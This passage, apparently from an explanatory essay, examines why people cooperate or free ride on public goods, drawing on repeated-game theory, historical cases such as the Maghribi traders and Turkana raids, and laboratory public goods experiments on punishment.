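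| Choices | Good by the first donor's standards | Good by the second donor's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their favourites | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| First gives to flood defences, second to favourite | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| First gives to favourite, second to flood defences | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Both give to flood defences | 2,000 | 2,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither donor keeps any of the money. Each does better by supporting their favourite, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both paid for flood defences. They could escape the dilemma if each gave enough weight to the other's aims. A donor who moves a euro to flood defences achieves half a unit less good by their own standards and one unit more by the other donor's, so they break even if they give the other's aims a weight of one half. But a donor who thinks the other's ideals are mistaken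 may see no reason to give them any weight.

The loss can grow with the number of donors. Suppose 100 people each have a favourite cause that nobody else values, but all share the same second choice. If they all fund the second choice instead of their favourites, they can achieve 100,000 units by each person's standards rather than 1,500. But if each person thinks their favourite is ten times as good as the shared cause, pooling their money helps only when there are more than ten donors. The dilemma doesn't arise when donors agree completely, and donors who pay for opposing campaigns may cancel each other out.

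### What goodwill leaves undone

People who agree about everything still have to decide who does what. Suppose 100 kind neighbours all know that an old man needs a lift to hospital, but they cannot contact one another. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of setting out, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody comes. If each has a 1 in 20 chance, the chance that nobody comes falls below 1 per cent, but on average five cars arrive. A rota would solve this by assigning one driver in advance.

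People who cared about everyone equally would have no reason to understate what street lighting is worth to them, as households do in Mailath and Postlewaite's model. But somebody would still have to ask them, combine the answers and notice when needs change. A reader commenting on Econlib's *G. A. Cohen's Bizarre Camping Trip* (2021) argued that a few people who know each other well can do this easily, but that in a nation prices do it better than central planning. This is a serious objection to planning by goodwill alone, although prices reflect only the needs that people can pay to meet.

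### Should institutions assume that everyone is a knave?

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave, with no aim except private interest. He found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and gave two reasons for it. People behave worse for a party than for themselves, because their own side's approval removes the restraint of honour. Also, honest members of an assembly make no difference if self-interest sways the majority, because the majority decides.

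Both reasons apply to bodies that hold power over other people. They don't carry over easily to a fund in which a knave can withhold one euro but cannot take the other 99. The maxim is more useful for a shared pasture, where one person's overgrazing can lead everyone else to overgraze. Hume's own example doesn't rely wholly on knaves. He thought the House of Commons could have stripped the Crown of its power, and that the Crown held it back with paid offices for members and the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house". Designing for knaves may also discourage people who would have contributed freely.

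The philosopher G. A. Cohen began *Why Not Socialism?* (2009) with a camping trip on which friends share their equipment, food and work. Jacobin's *G. A. Cohen Showed Why We Should All Be Socialists* (2022) retells his parody of the alternative, in which a camper who finds an apple tree wants less work, more room in the tent or extra bacon in return for sharing it. In an extract in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2009), Cohen called the trip's circumstances "multiply special" and rejected the inference that a whole society could run the same way. He thought the main obstacle was less human selfishness than "our lack of a suitable organisational technology", a phrase quoted in the London Review of Books' *Why Not Socialism?*. On this view, people may already be generous enough but not know how to put their generosity to use among strangers.

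When the fund pays each member 4 cents per euro given, givers must value other people's gains at 24 per cent of their own. If better management raised the payment to 8 cents, 12 per cent would be enough. Battaglini and Palfrey's volunteer-based organisation works similarly, by making sure that nobody's effort is wasted. Better design can therefore make up for a shortage of generosity. But this also makes Cohen's diagnosis hard to test, because one can nearly always claim that better rules would have saved a failed scheme. Crooked Timber's *Why Not Socialism? by G.A. Cohen* (2009) describes him as refusing to pretend either that the technology exists or that the search for it is futile. That position is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the search to succeed.

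The libertarian philosopher Jason Brennan replied in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014) that Cohen had compared ideal socialism with capitalism as it is. As Jacobin recounts, Brennan parodied Cohen's argument using the cartoon *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, whose characters are all friends and none of them poor, but who own businesses and trade. He was right that a fair comparison needs the same kind of people on both sides. His example suggests that large groups of good people might cooperate through markets, not that they cannot cooperate. It does not resolve the problem of scale, though, because the cartoon village is as small and friendly as Cohen's camping trip.

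### Unlikely and unable

David Estlund, another philosopher, rejected the inference from "people won't" to "people can't". In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he argued that people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and did not give up. Any member of the fund can pay in a euro. If 40 of them selfishly refuse, that may be a good reason to predict a shortfall, but it doesn't show that they were unable to give or had no duty to.

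This is a sound reply to anyone who says that selfishness excuses people from contributing, but it doesn't answer the warning that a system shouldn't depend on everyone being unselfish, which is about what people will do. Estlund accepted this difference and did not recommend building institutions that would fail because people wouldn't comply. His test also suits some motives better than others. People can pay their fair share by deciding to, but they may try hard to care about a million strangers and fail.

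The political theorist Joseph Carens tried to combine unselfish motives with the information that prices carry. In *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981), he proposed keeping markets and wages but using taxes to give everyone the same income. People would still try to earn as much as they could before tax, because they saw it as a social duty and found satisfaction in fulfilling it. High pre-tax wages would still show where work was most in demand.

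Equal sharing requires more of people than the fund does. Suppose a worker in a society of a million could earn 25 euros by working an extra hour, and values the lost leisure at 20 euros. Even a selfish person would work that hour for ordinary pay. Under equal sharing, the worker keeps almost none of the 25 euros, and will work the hour only if they value other people's income at least 80 per cent as much as their own. To work as long as they would for ordinary pay, they would have to value strangers' income as highly as their own.

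Carens could answer that duty doesn't depend on such weights. A person might resolve to work as hard as they would for ordinary pay. But reciprocators will want to know whether others are doing the same, and pre-tax wages don't show what people could have earned. If a surgeon takes an easier job, her neighbours can't easily tell whether she is shirking or exhausted.

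## Can people hold one another to agreements without a state?

People can hold one another to agreements without a state if they expect to deal with one another again and can find out who has broken their word. Medieval merchants and East African herders have been able to find this out, and have kept up cooperation in groups of several hundred. Larger groups find it harder because news of broken agreements spreads less reliably and each member can leave the punishing to somebody else.

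### Why repetition changes the incentives

Suppose the 100 members face the same choice about the fund every year. They agree that everyone will give each year until someone refuses, and that after that they will all stop giving for good.

A member who sticks to the agreement gains 3 euros a year. A member who cheats gains 3.96 euros in the first year, since the other 99 still give, and nothing after that. The better choice depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a euro that arrives next year. If *δ* is 0.9, a euro is worth 90 cents when it is a year away and 81 cents when it is two years away. Sticking to the agreement is then worth

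3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*),

which comes to 30 euros, far more than the 3.96 from cheating. Cheating pays only if *δ* is below about 0.24, so that a member values next year's euro at less than a quarter of this year's.

The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, writes *y* for the payoff from cheating while others cooperate, *x* for the payoff when all cooperate, and *w* for the payoff when nobody does. In these terms the agreement holds if *x*/(1 − *δ*) is at least *y* + *δw*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to

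*δ* ≥ (*y* − *x*) / (*y* − *w*).

The threat is believable because once the others have stopped giving, each member does best to stop as well. But the agreement holds only if the members don't know which year will be the last. Nobody would have a reason to give in a known final year, so nobody would have anything to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. If the end is uncertain, *δ* also has to reflect the chance that there will be no next year.

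Group size makes little difference to this calculation. If each euro always produces 4 euros, shared equally, the lowest workable *δ* is 0.17 for ten members and 0.25 for a million. A million moderately patient egoists could keep the agreement if everyone could see what everyone else did and never made a mistake.

### What the folk theorem proves

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because many of them knew it before anyone published it. It applies when the same players repeat a game with no known end and observe every past choice. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could jointly achieve are the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than they could secure if all the others tried to keep that player's payoff low.

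In the fund, a member can always secure zero by keeping the euro, so a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. All 100 members might give every year. They might all give only one year in ten and gain 30 cents a year on average. Or 70 members might give every year and gain 1.80 euros each, while 30 never give and gain 2.80. Each of the 70 keeps giving because they believe the others would stop if they did. Nobody ever giving is also an equilibrium.

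Threats can even sustain a harmful custom. If the members could also damage one another's property, they could threaten to do so to make everyone throw a euro into the river once a year. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested people can sometimes cooperate without a state, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that what they cooperate on will be worthwhile.

### Taylor's case against Hobbes

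Taylor used the theory of repeated games to challenge what he considered the most persuasive justification of the state, the argument from Hobbes that people need a government because they cannot otherwise provide themselves with peace and other public goods. He accepted that self-interested people will not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once, but he argued that many public goods don't have that structure. Some are closer to the assurance game, and others resemble the game of Chicken, in which each person would rather leave a job to somebody else but would do it if nobody else did. Where people do face a prisoner's dilemma, they usually face it repeatedly, so they can make their cooperation depend on what others did last time.

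Taylor also pointed out that Hobbes's remedy presupposes cooperation. A rational egoist has no more reason to pay voluntarily for a police force than for any other public good, so anyone who thinks egoists cannot cooperate has to explain how they could set up a state. This is a good objection to the idea that people create a government by agreement, but it doesn't show that government has no advantage once it exists. A ruler who can keep a few thousand soldiers loyal can tax millions of people, and keeping those soldiers loyal is a much smaller problem of cooperation than getting millions to contribute voluntarily.

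Another objection is that Hobbes took people's preferences as fixed. Taylor suggested that living under a state might change them, and so create or worsen the problem the state is supposed to solve.

He was cautious about large groups. He called conditional cooperation "a very precarious business", and the effect of group size he took most seriously was that such cooperation becomes harder as groups grow. The decentralised sanctions he trusted most, such as gossip, ridicule and shaming, belong to communities whose members share beliefs and deal with one another directly in many parts of life. Such communities have to be fairly small. He thought a very large group might still succeed if it consisted of local branches small enough for these pressures to work.

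### Why larger groups find it harder

Suppose each member of the fund intends to contribute but has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing to, perhaps through illness. If one missed contribution ends the agreement, an agreement between two people will last about 50 years on average, but one among 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of ending in the first year.

The members could overlook a few lapses, but cheating could then pass for a lapse. Suppose they see only the total in the fund, have a discount factor of 0.9, and stop giving for good if too many euros are missing. A group of 100 can overlook three missing euros. The agreement then lasts 54 years on average, and nobody gains by cheating. If the group overlooked four, people would gain by cheating, because one more missing euro would end the agreement only if exactly four other people had lapsed, and the chance of that would be only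 1.4 per cent. In a group of 10,000, about 100 euros go missing by accident every year, give or take about ten. One more makes so little difference that no limit will deter cheating.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson found a related difficulty in a 1988 evolutionary model. In the model, randomly formed groups contain free riders and people who cooperate if at least a certain number of others did so the last time. If that number is high, a few conditional cooperators among free riders soon give up, so cooperation is hard to start. If it is low, free riders do well at the cooperators' expense. They concluded that as groups grow, the conditions under which this kind of reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive.

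Withdrawing cooperation hurts only the cheat in a pair, but in a group of 100 it also hurts the 98 people who did nothing wrong. They may mistake it for more free riding and stop contributing too.

### Who will do the punishing?

A group that can identify the cheat can avoid this by punishing only that person, for example with a fine or a beating. But someone has to do the punishing. Suppose a member of the fund could spend 1 euro to make a free rider give every year from now on. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gifts would be worth 40 euros to the group but only 40 cents to the member who did the punishing, so everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. Leaving the punishment of free riders to others is called second-order free riding.

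One proposed answer is to punish those who fail to punish. Someone then has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on, but each further level can take less effort, because enforcers have little to do when most people follow a rule. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, cites a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which even a weak tendency to copy the majority can then keep people punishing.

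Another answer is to share the work of punishing. In earlier models, people punished on their own and often lost more than they gained by it. LAist describes a model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) in which members first meet and decide together whether and how to punish, so each bears only part of the burden.

Some researchers instead explain punishment by competition between groups. Within a group, people who cooperate but don't punish do better than those who do both. But a group with many punishers may outlast its rivals, or its rivals may imitate it. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* treats this as a plausible explanation of large-scale warfare and the shared management of resources. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that competition between groups isn't needed. In its simulations, people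 punish only some of the time, those they punish become more cooperative, and everyone belongs to several overlapping groups. Under these conditions, punishers gain enough from punishing for it to spread.

A group can also leave punishment to particular people. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that members of laboratory groups tacitly left punishing to whoever could do it most cheaply, even when that person ended up worse off. But *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that people contributed less to others when their punishers were paid, apparently because payment makes it unclear whether someone is punishing out of principle or for the money.

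These proposals show that cooperation can survive second-order free riding, but most of them come from models or laboratory experiments. The problem is easiest to solve when punishers lose nothing by punishing. Refusing to do business with a cheat may even be profitable, and Avner Greif based his account of medieval trade on this possibility.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers in a storeroom known as the Geniza. A merchant in Fustat might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them and lie about the price, or disappear with them.

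In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) restated a theory he first proposed in 1989. Maghribi merchants hired mainly other Maghribis, shared news about one another's conduct, and expected one another to shun anyone who had cheated. Greif called this arrangement a coalition.

Greif argues that even merchants whom an agent never cheated have a reason to avoid him, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose that an agent can steal goods worth 100, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that three agencies in ten end each year for reasons unrelated to conduct. An agent with a clean record can always find another job, so 10 a year is enough to keep him honest, since 10/(1 − 0.9) is 100. A known cheat can expect no further work once his present job ends. Honesty earns him his pay only until then, so he must be paid 37 a year. Each merchant therefore saves money by avoiding him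 and needs no public spirit to do so. But this works only as long as merchants expect one another to avoid cheats. If they did not, a cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent and would cost no more to employ.

Greif cites a letter in which Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complained that nobody had been "repudiated as much as I have been". In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused a Tunisian trader of holding back the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the Tunisian money then refused to pay him.

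Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's theory. They argued that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents abroad. They accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally. According to Greif, they also argued that the Geniza is a poor guide to how much the law mattered, because the synagogue's rule was to keep papers in Hebrew script, while Muslim courts used Arabic.

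Greif replied that he had never denied that the Maghribis went to court. By his count, all the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cited contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct, none of them in a Muslim court. In the main published collection of 745 documents, at most six are court records of such disputes. He added that the Geniza holds many legal papers in both scripts on other matters, such as marriages and property. He also argued that the traders did little business through outsiders. Between six and ten of the agents and partners in the sources his critics used were Muslims, compared with at least 550 Maghribis.

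The small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that the courts were weak, because a court that everybody feared would also see few cases. Greif acknowledged this and pointed to other evidence of weakness. In 1085 a merchant in Alexandria was still pursuing a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts since about 1075. The Fustat merchant had also appealed to a Jewish court several times without success before he threatened to make the Tunisian's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". In that dispute, at least, the court seems to have served partly as a place to publicise a grievance.

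The two sides ended up closer than their language suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes his critics as writing in 2008 that the legal system was the main means of enforcement, and in 2012 that enforcement combined reputation and law. That chronology comes from one of the parties, but if the later wording is the critics' position, both sides agree that the Maghribis used both. Judging by the letters, reputation was probably more important than law.

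The Maghribis therefore show that several hundred people scattered across the Mediterranean can keep one another fairly honest with little help from courts. But they lived under rulers whose courts they could use, and did use for debts and inheritances, so their case doesn't show that people can trade without a state. Their problem was also easier than paying for a public good, because merchants can cut a cheat off from the profits of trade.

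### A judge with no police

Gossip works less well when merchants come from many places and seldom meet the same person twice. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model of how a private judge could take its place. They had in mind the law merchant, the body of commercial custom that medieval traders applied to one another, and the great fairs of Champagne in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The system works as follows:

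1. Before trading, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other party has ignored an earlier judgment.
2. A merchant who has paid for this check can complain to the judge if the other party cheats.
3. The judge orders the cheat to pay compensation but cannot force him to.
4. If he doesn't pay, the judge records it, and merchants who check his record refuse to deal with him.

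If honest trade earns a merchant 10 at every fair and the discount factor from one fair to the next is 0.9, his future trade is worth 90, so he will pay any award against him smaller than that to keep trading. Merchants have a reason to pay to check a trading partner's record, because they cannot complain about him otherwise. Each merchant needs to know about only one partner at a time, so the system can serve far more people than could ever know one another. It relies on the judge being honest and on cheats being unable to return under another name.

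Edwards and Ogilvie raised a serious objection to the model as a description of the Champagne fairs. In another 2012 article, *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, they argued that public authorities made the fairs work. The counts of Champagne protected merchants, provided courts, and appointed wardens who could compel people to obey judgments. Edwards and Ogilvie found no good evidence that private judges had enforced contracts there. If they are right, the model still shows how shared records could extend trust among strangers, but the fairs, its most famous example, relied on public enforcement.

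### Turkana raiding parties

War is a harder test than trade, because a man who runs away may save his life while the rest of his people still benefit from a victory. The Turkana are nomadic herders in northern Kenya with no central political authority of their own. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 of their recent raids on neighbouring peoples. The larger raiding parties had several hundred warriors, many of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Mathew puts each man's risk of dying on a raid at about 1 per cent.

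Some men deserted on the way or hung back in the fighting. Their communities punished them with criticism, and sometimes with a fine or a beating from men of their own age group, who were born within four to seven years of one another and spent much of their time together. According to *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a beating usually involved tying the man to a tree.

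To find out how the Turkana deal with second-order free riding, Mathew told adults stories about a warrior who sees another man act as a coward. Listeners disapproved much more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved still more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man, and they were more likely to think a punishment wrong if he had acted without consulting others. The Turkana thus seem to combine two of the theoretical answers, by sharing the work of punishing and by thinking badly of those who shirk it. But these were reactions to made-up stories, and Mathew found no reported case of anyone punishing a man for failing to punish. She suggested that milder consequences might be enough, since joining in a punishment is a much smaller burden than going to war.

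The evidence that punishment sustains the raids is suggestive but not conclusive. The study has no comparison group of Turkana who raid without punishing deserters. According to its *Supporting Information*, Mathew recruited the participants in one town near the ethnic border, during fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, so the findings may not hold for all Turkana. Warriors can also have private reasons to fight. The review *When cooperation begets cooperation* notes that in small-scale societies, men who take part in successful raids often gain status or valuable goods, and are commonly free to drop out beforehand. Stolen livestock may work partly as one of Olson's selective incentives.

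The Turkana also don't live entirely outside a state. In a doctoral thesis on violence between the Turkana and the Samburu around the Kenyan town of Baragoi, Okumu treats the Kenyan state as a participant, partly because police reservists have joined in raids. The state's involvement doesn't explain why Turkana communities punish their own deserters, but it makes the raids an imperfect guide to war before states existed.

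The raids show that several hundred people can cooperate at the risk of their lives without a government to command them, although physical force backs the arrangement. Mathew and Boyd argued that the norms of Turkana warfare benefit the whole ethnic group of about half a million people, often at the expense of smaller groups within it. That many people may share the norms and benefit from them, but they don't all act together. Each raid draws on a few hundred men, and age-mates who know the offender punish him, much as in Taylor's large group made up of local branches.

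It is hard to say how common such arrangements have been. In a sample of 131 societies, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* found evidence of offences connected with warfare in only 6.9 per cent of the ethnographic documents, fewer than for any other kind of offence it covered. Ethnographers may simply have seldom seen or recorded them. Boyd and Richerson, in a later paper on mobile hunter-gatherers, present evidence that foragers, like herders, cooperated in large numbers without a state, on communal hunts and shared structures as well as in war.

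## How do people behave in experiments where free riding pays?

In experiments played for real money, people usually give a good deal to the group at first and less each time they play again. The pattern is much the same in large and small groups. A group can stop the decline if its members can respond to individual free riders, but penalizing them often costs the group more than the extra giving brings in.

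### The usual course of the game

Economists study free riding with the public goods game, a small version of the 100-member fund. Players decide privately how much of their money to put into a common pot. The same people typically play ten rounds and know when the game will end. If all the players were self-interested, and knew that they all were, they would give nothing in any round, just as in a fund whose final year is known.

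In most experiments with ten or fewer players, average giving starts at between 30 and 50 per cent of players' money and then falls from round to round. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues report a typical case in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019). Students in groups of eight had 1.20 euros each per round, and every euro put into a shared pot paid 25 cents to each member. On average they gave 42 per cent of their money in the first round and 13 per cent in the tenth.

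### Why giving declines

The decline may happen because many people give less when others give less, rather than because they gradually discover that it pays to be selfish. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) found evidence for this explanation. They asked players how much they would give for each average amount the others might give, with real money depending on the answers. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and a third were free riders. The game had only one round, so the conditional cooperators could not have been trying to encourage others to give later.

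Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that giving declines because many conditional cooperators want to give somewhat less than the others do. Suppose everyone in a group gives 40 per cent in the first round, then in each later round gives four-fifths of what the others gave in the previous one. Giving drops to 16 per cent by the fifth round and 5 per cent by the tenth, even though nobody set out to free ride. Someone who saw only the last round might conclude that nearly everyone was selfish.

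If people's giving depends on what they expect of others, two groups with the same attitudes can give different amounts. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Most students in all four countries were conditional cooperators, to a similar degree. The American and British students gave more, mainly because they expected others to give more. The players were anonymous and played only once, so they must have brought these expectations to the experiment. In the World Values Survey, 5 per cent of people in Britain and 6 per cent in the United States say that most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 14 per cent in Turkey and 20 per cent in Morocco.

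Such expectations may often be too low. *Homo cooperans* (Falk, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries. According to SAFE (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, players chose between a higher payment for themselves and a lower one that triggered a donation to fight global warming if another participant made the same choice. About two-thirds cooperated, and people generally underestimated how willing others were to do so. But this game was easier than the fund in one respect, because a player who wanted the donation could not get it by leaving the sacrifice to the other person.

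### Does giving collapse in large groups?

Weimann and colleagues linked four German laboratories over the internet to test Olson's claim that large groups are unlikely to provide a public good. They ran eight groups of 60 and eight of about 100 at each of two rates of return. In one condition, which closely matched the 100-member fund, each euro contributed paid 4 cents to every member.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro given | First round | Tenth round | Average of all rounds |
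|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues concluded that large groups can provide a public good "in the same way as small groups". Their results contradict the prediction that large groups will give nothing, but small groups do badly in this game, and the large groups did too. Even in the best large-group condition, members obtained less than a quarter of the available gain, and by the tenth round they were giving 8 per cent.

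The comparison also favours the large groups, because a euro given in the group of 100 with the 4-cent return produced 4 euros in total, while a euro given in the group of eight produced only 2. With a 2-cent return, a euro produced 2 euros in the group of 100 as well, and members gave half as much on average as those in the groups of eight. But size made hardly any difference among medium-sized and large groups when a euro produced the same total. When it produced 1.20 euros, groups of 20, 30 and 60 gave 12, 10 and 11 per cent on average. When it produced 3.60 euros, groups of 30 and 60 both gave 26 per cent.

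To explain these patterns, Weimann and colleagues proposed that giving depends on how obvious the benefit of cooperating is. They measured this by the gap between the return and 1/*n*, the return at which a group of *n* members breaks even on a gift. The gap is the average member's net gain from a gift of one euro, which was 12.5 cents in the groups of eight and 1 cent in the groups of 100 with the 2-cent return. It predicted giving better than the alternatives in most of their analyses, although they did not measure what the players noticed.

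A larger experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people play online, one round a day for 14 days, and compared them with a group of 100. Each point given produced 10 points in total in both groups, so it made the average member about 0.09 points better off in the smaller group and 0.009 in the larger. Average giving was indistinguishable between the two groups, although the larger one should have given much less if the size of this gain matters. Giving began at close to half of what players had, rose slightly for about three rounds and then fell, though more slowly than in a typical small laboratory group.

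Pereda and colleagues ran only one group of 1,000, so they could not tell how much another such group might differ. The difference could be considerable, since two of their groups of 100 behaved quite differently under identical conditions. An earlier experiment shows that a large group can stop cooperating altogether. In 1994 Isaac and colleagues ran one group of 40 in a single session for cash, with a return of 3 cents per dollar. According to Weimann and colleagues, its members were giving about 5 per cent by the fifth round and nothing by the tenth.

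The way Pereda and colleagues reported the results to players had a clearer effect than group size. Players who saw only the average contribution mostly gave middling amounts. Among players who saw only how many people had given each amount, many were giving everything and many were giving nothing by the sixth round. This suggests that what the organisers of a real fund publish can change what members do.

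Giving need not decline even in a large group. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) combined a public goods game, played in groups averaging 39 members, with a series of two-person games. After each round, members could pay 6 units to give 18 to either of two fixed neighbours. In some groups, members could see what their neighbours had put into the common pot, and they withheld help from neighbours who had put in less than they had. Contributions to the pot stayed stable for 20 rounds in these groups but fell in the groups without this information. A low contributor gave more in the next round if both neighbours had withheld help, but not if only one had.

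Hauser and colleagues then tried the same thing with 1,000 people sharing one pot, each of whom had a single partner and saw only that partner's contribution. Giving again held steady when partners could respond to it and declined when they could not. Letting partners respond raised average giving by about 1.5 units out of 20, compared with 5.7 in the first experiment. The arrangement works only if partners have something to withhold, so it would do little among people who have no other dealings with one another.

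### What happens when players can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce a particular person's earnings, so that giving less was no longer their only response to free riders. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a free rider's contribution fell below what the group usually gave. They did so even when they had nothing to gain, so second-order free riding did not prevent punishment here. The prospect of punishment led people to give more.

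Later work showed that this result depends on who plays. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token given to the group paid 0.4 tokens to each member. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend one token to take three away from another member. The table shows the average number of tokens students gave in seven of the cities.

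| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Melbourne gave less than those in any other city when there was no punishment, but more than twice as much as students in Athens when there was. Punishment raised giving in 11 of the 16 cities and had no clear effect in the other five.

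The main reason for the difference was antisocial punishment, meaning the punishment of people who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment in a city, the less its students gave. Revenge probably explains much of this punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had given a lot. Across the whole sample, those who had just been punished did more antisocial punishing in the next round.

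Weber and colleagues' study supports this explanation. Players could punish in only one round, so they had no chance to take revenge, and antisocial punishment differed little between the American, British, Moroccan and Turkish students. But in Herrmann and colleagues' repeated game, antisocial punishment was much more common in Istanbul than in Boston or Nottingham.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. They suggested that informal punishment works best alongside effective courts and police, rather than as a substitute for them. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways.

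### Choosing to be punishable

Players in these experiments had to accept the experimenter's rules, but in 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between two sets. In each of 30 rounds, the 12 members of a group decided whether to play with or without sanctions. Those who chose sanctions could pay to reward or punish one another. Only 37 per cent chose sanctions in the first round, but 93 per cent did in the last. In that round they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while the few playing without sanctions contributed 3.2.

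The original study had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). They decided in advance to count a replication as successful only if most players ended up choosing sanctions and those players gave more and earned more than the rest. Five laboratories met all the criteria. In Warsaw, 83 per cent chose sanctions, but their earnings were not clearly higher. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose sanctions, and they earned little more than the other players.

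Sanctions were popular even though, in all seven laboratories, players who chose them earned less for the first few rounds than players who did not. In Valencia, sanctions took about ten rounds to pay off. Players could see the average results of both options before they chose again.

People could leave the group that used sanctions after any round, so those who stayed were cooperating voluntarily, even though they faced fines. This shows that people sometimes accept penalties without being forced to. But the experiment gave them more reason to join than people often have, because only those who had chosen the same rules shared the pot. If the good had been clean air, people outside the group would have benefited too, and they might have done better by staying out, as in Dixit and Olson's model of voluntary participation.

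It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond Europe. Lo Iacono and colleagues had planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi but had to drop them during the pandemic. They mention another study that found similar results in Turkey. This is encouraging because punishment worked poorly in Istanbul when players had no choice about whether to have it.

### When punishment is worth its cost

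Punishment can increase giving and still leave a group poorer. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, each token spent on punishment also took three tokens from the person punished, so the group lost four. Each token given to the project made the group 0.6 tokens better off. A token spent on punishment therefore had to lead to almost seven tokens of extra giving before the group gained anything.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether punishment passes this test. Most studies varied one or two features of the game and fixed the rest at values that differed from study to study, so their results are hard to compare. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 versions of the game, in pairs that were identical except that one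 allowed punishment. The versions had 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds, and also differed in features such as the rate of return, the cost of punishing, and whether players could chat.

In two waves of experiments reported in their 2025 preprint, the researchers scored each group's earnings from 0, if nobody gave, to 1, if everybody gave everything and nobody spent money on penalties. In the first wave, punishment raised giving from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second, it raised giving from 74 to 82 per cent, and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance. On average, punishment led people to give more but left them no better off, and possibly worse off.

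The reported effect of punishment on welfare varied widely around these averages, from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, depending on the version of the game. The 43 per cent figure is less secure because it comes from the first wave, in which the researchers ran each version only once and had to pool similar versions to get an estimate. In the second wave, they ran 20 new pairs of games, registered in advance, with 8 to 12 groups for each version. The largest gain was then 29 per cent, and the largest loss was again 44 per cent.

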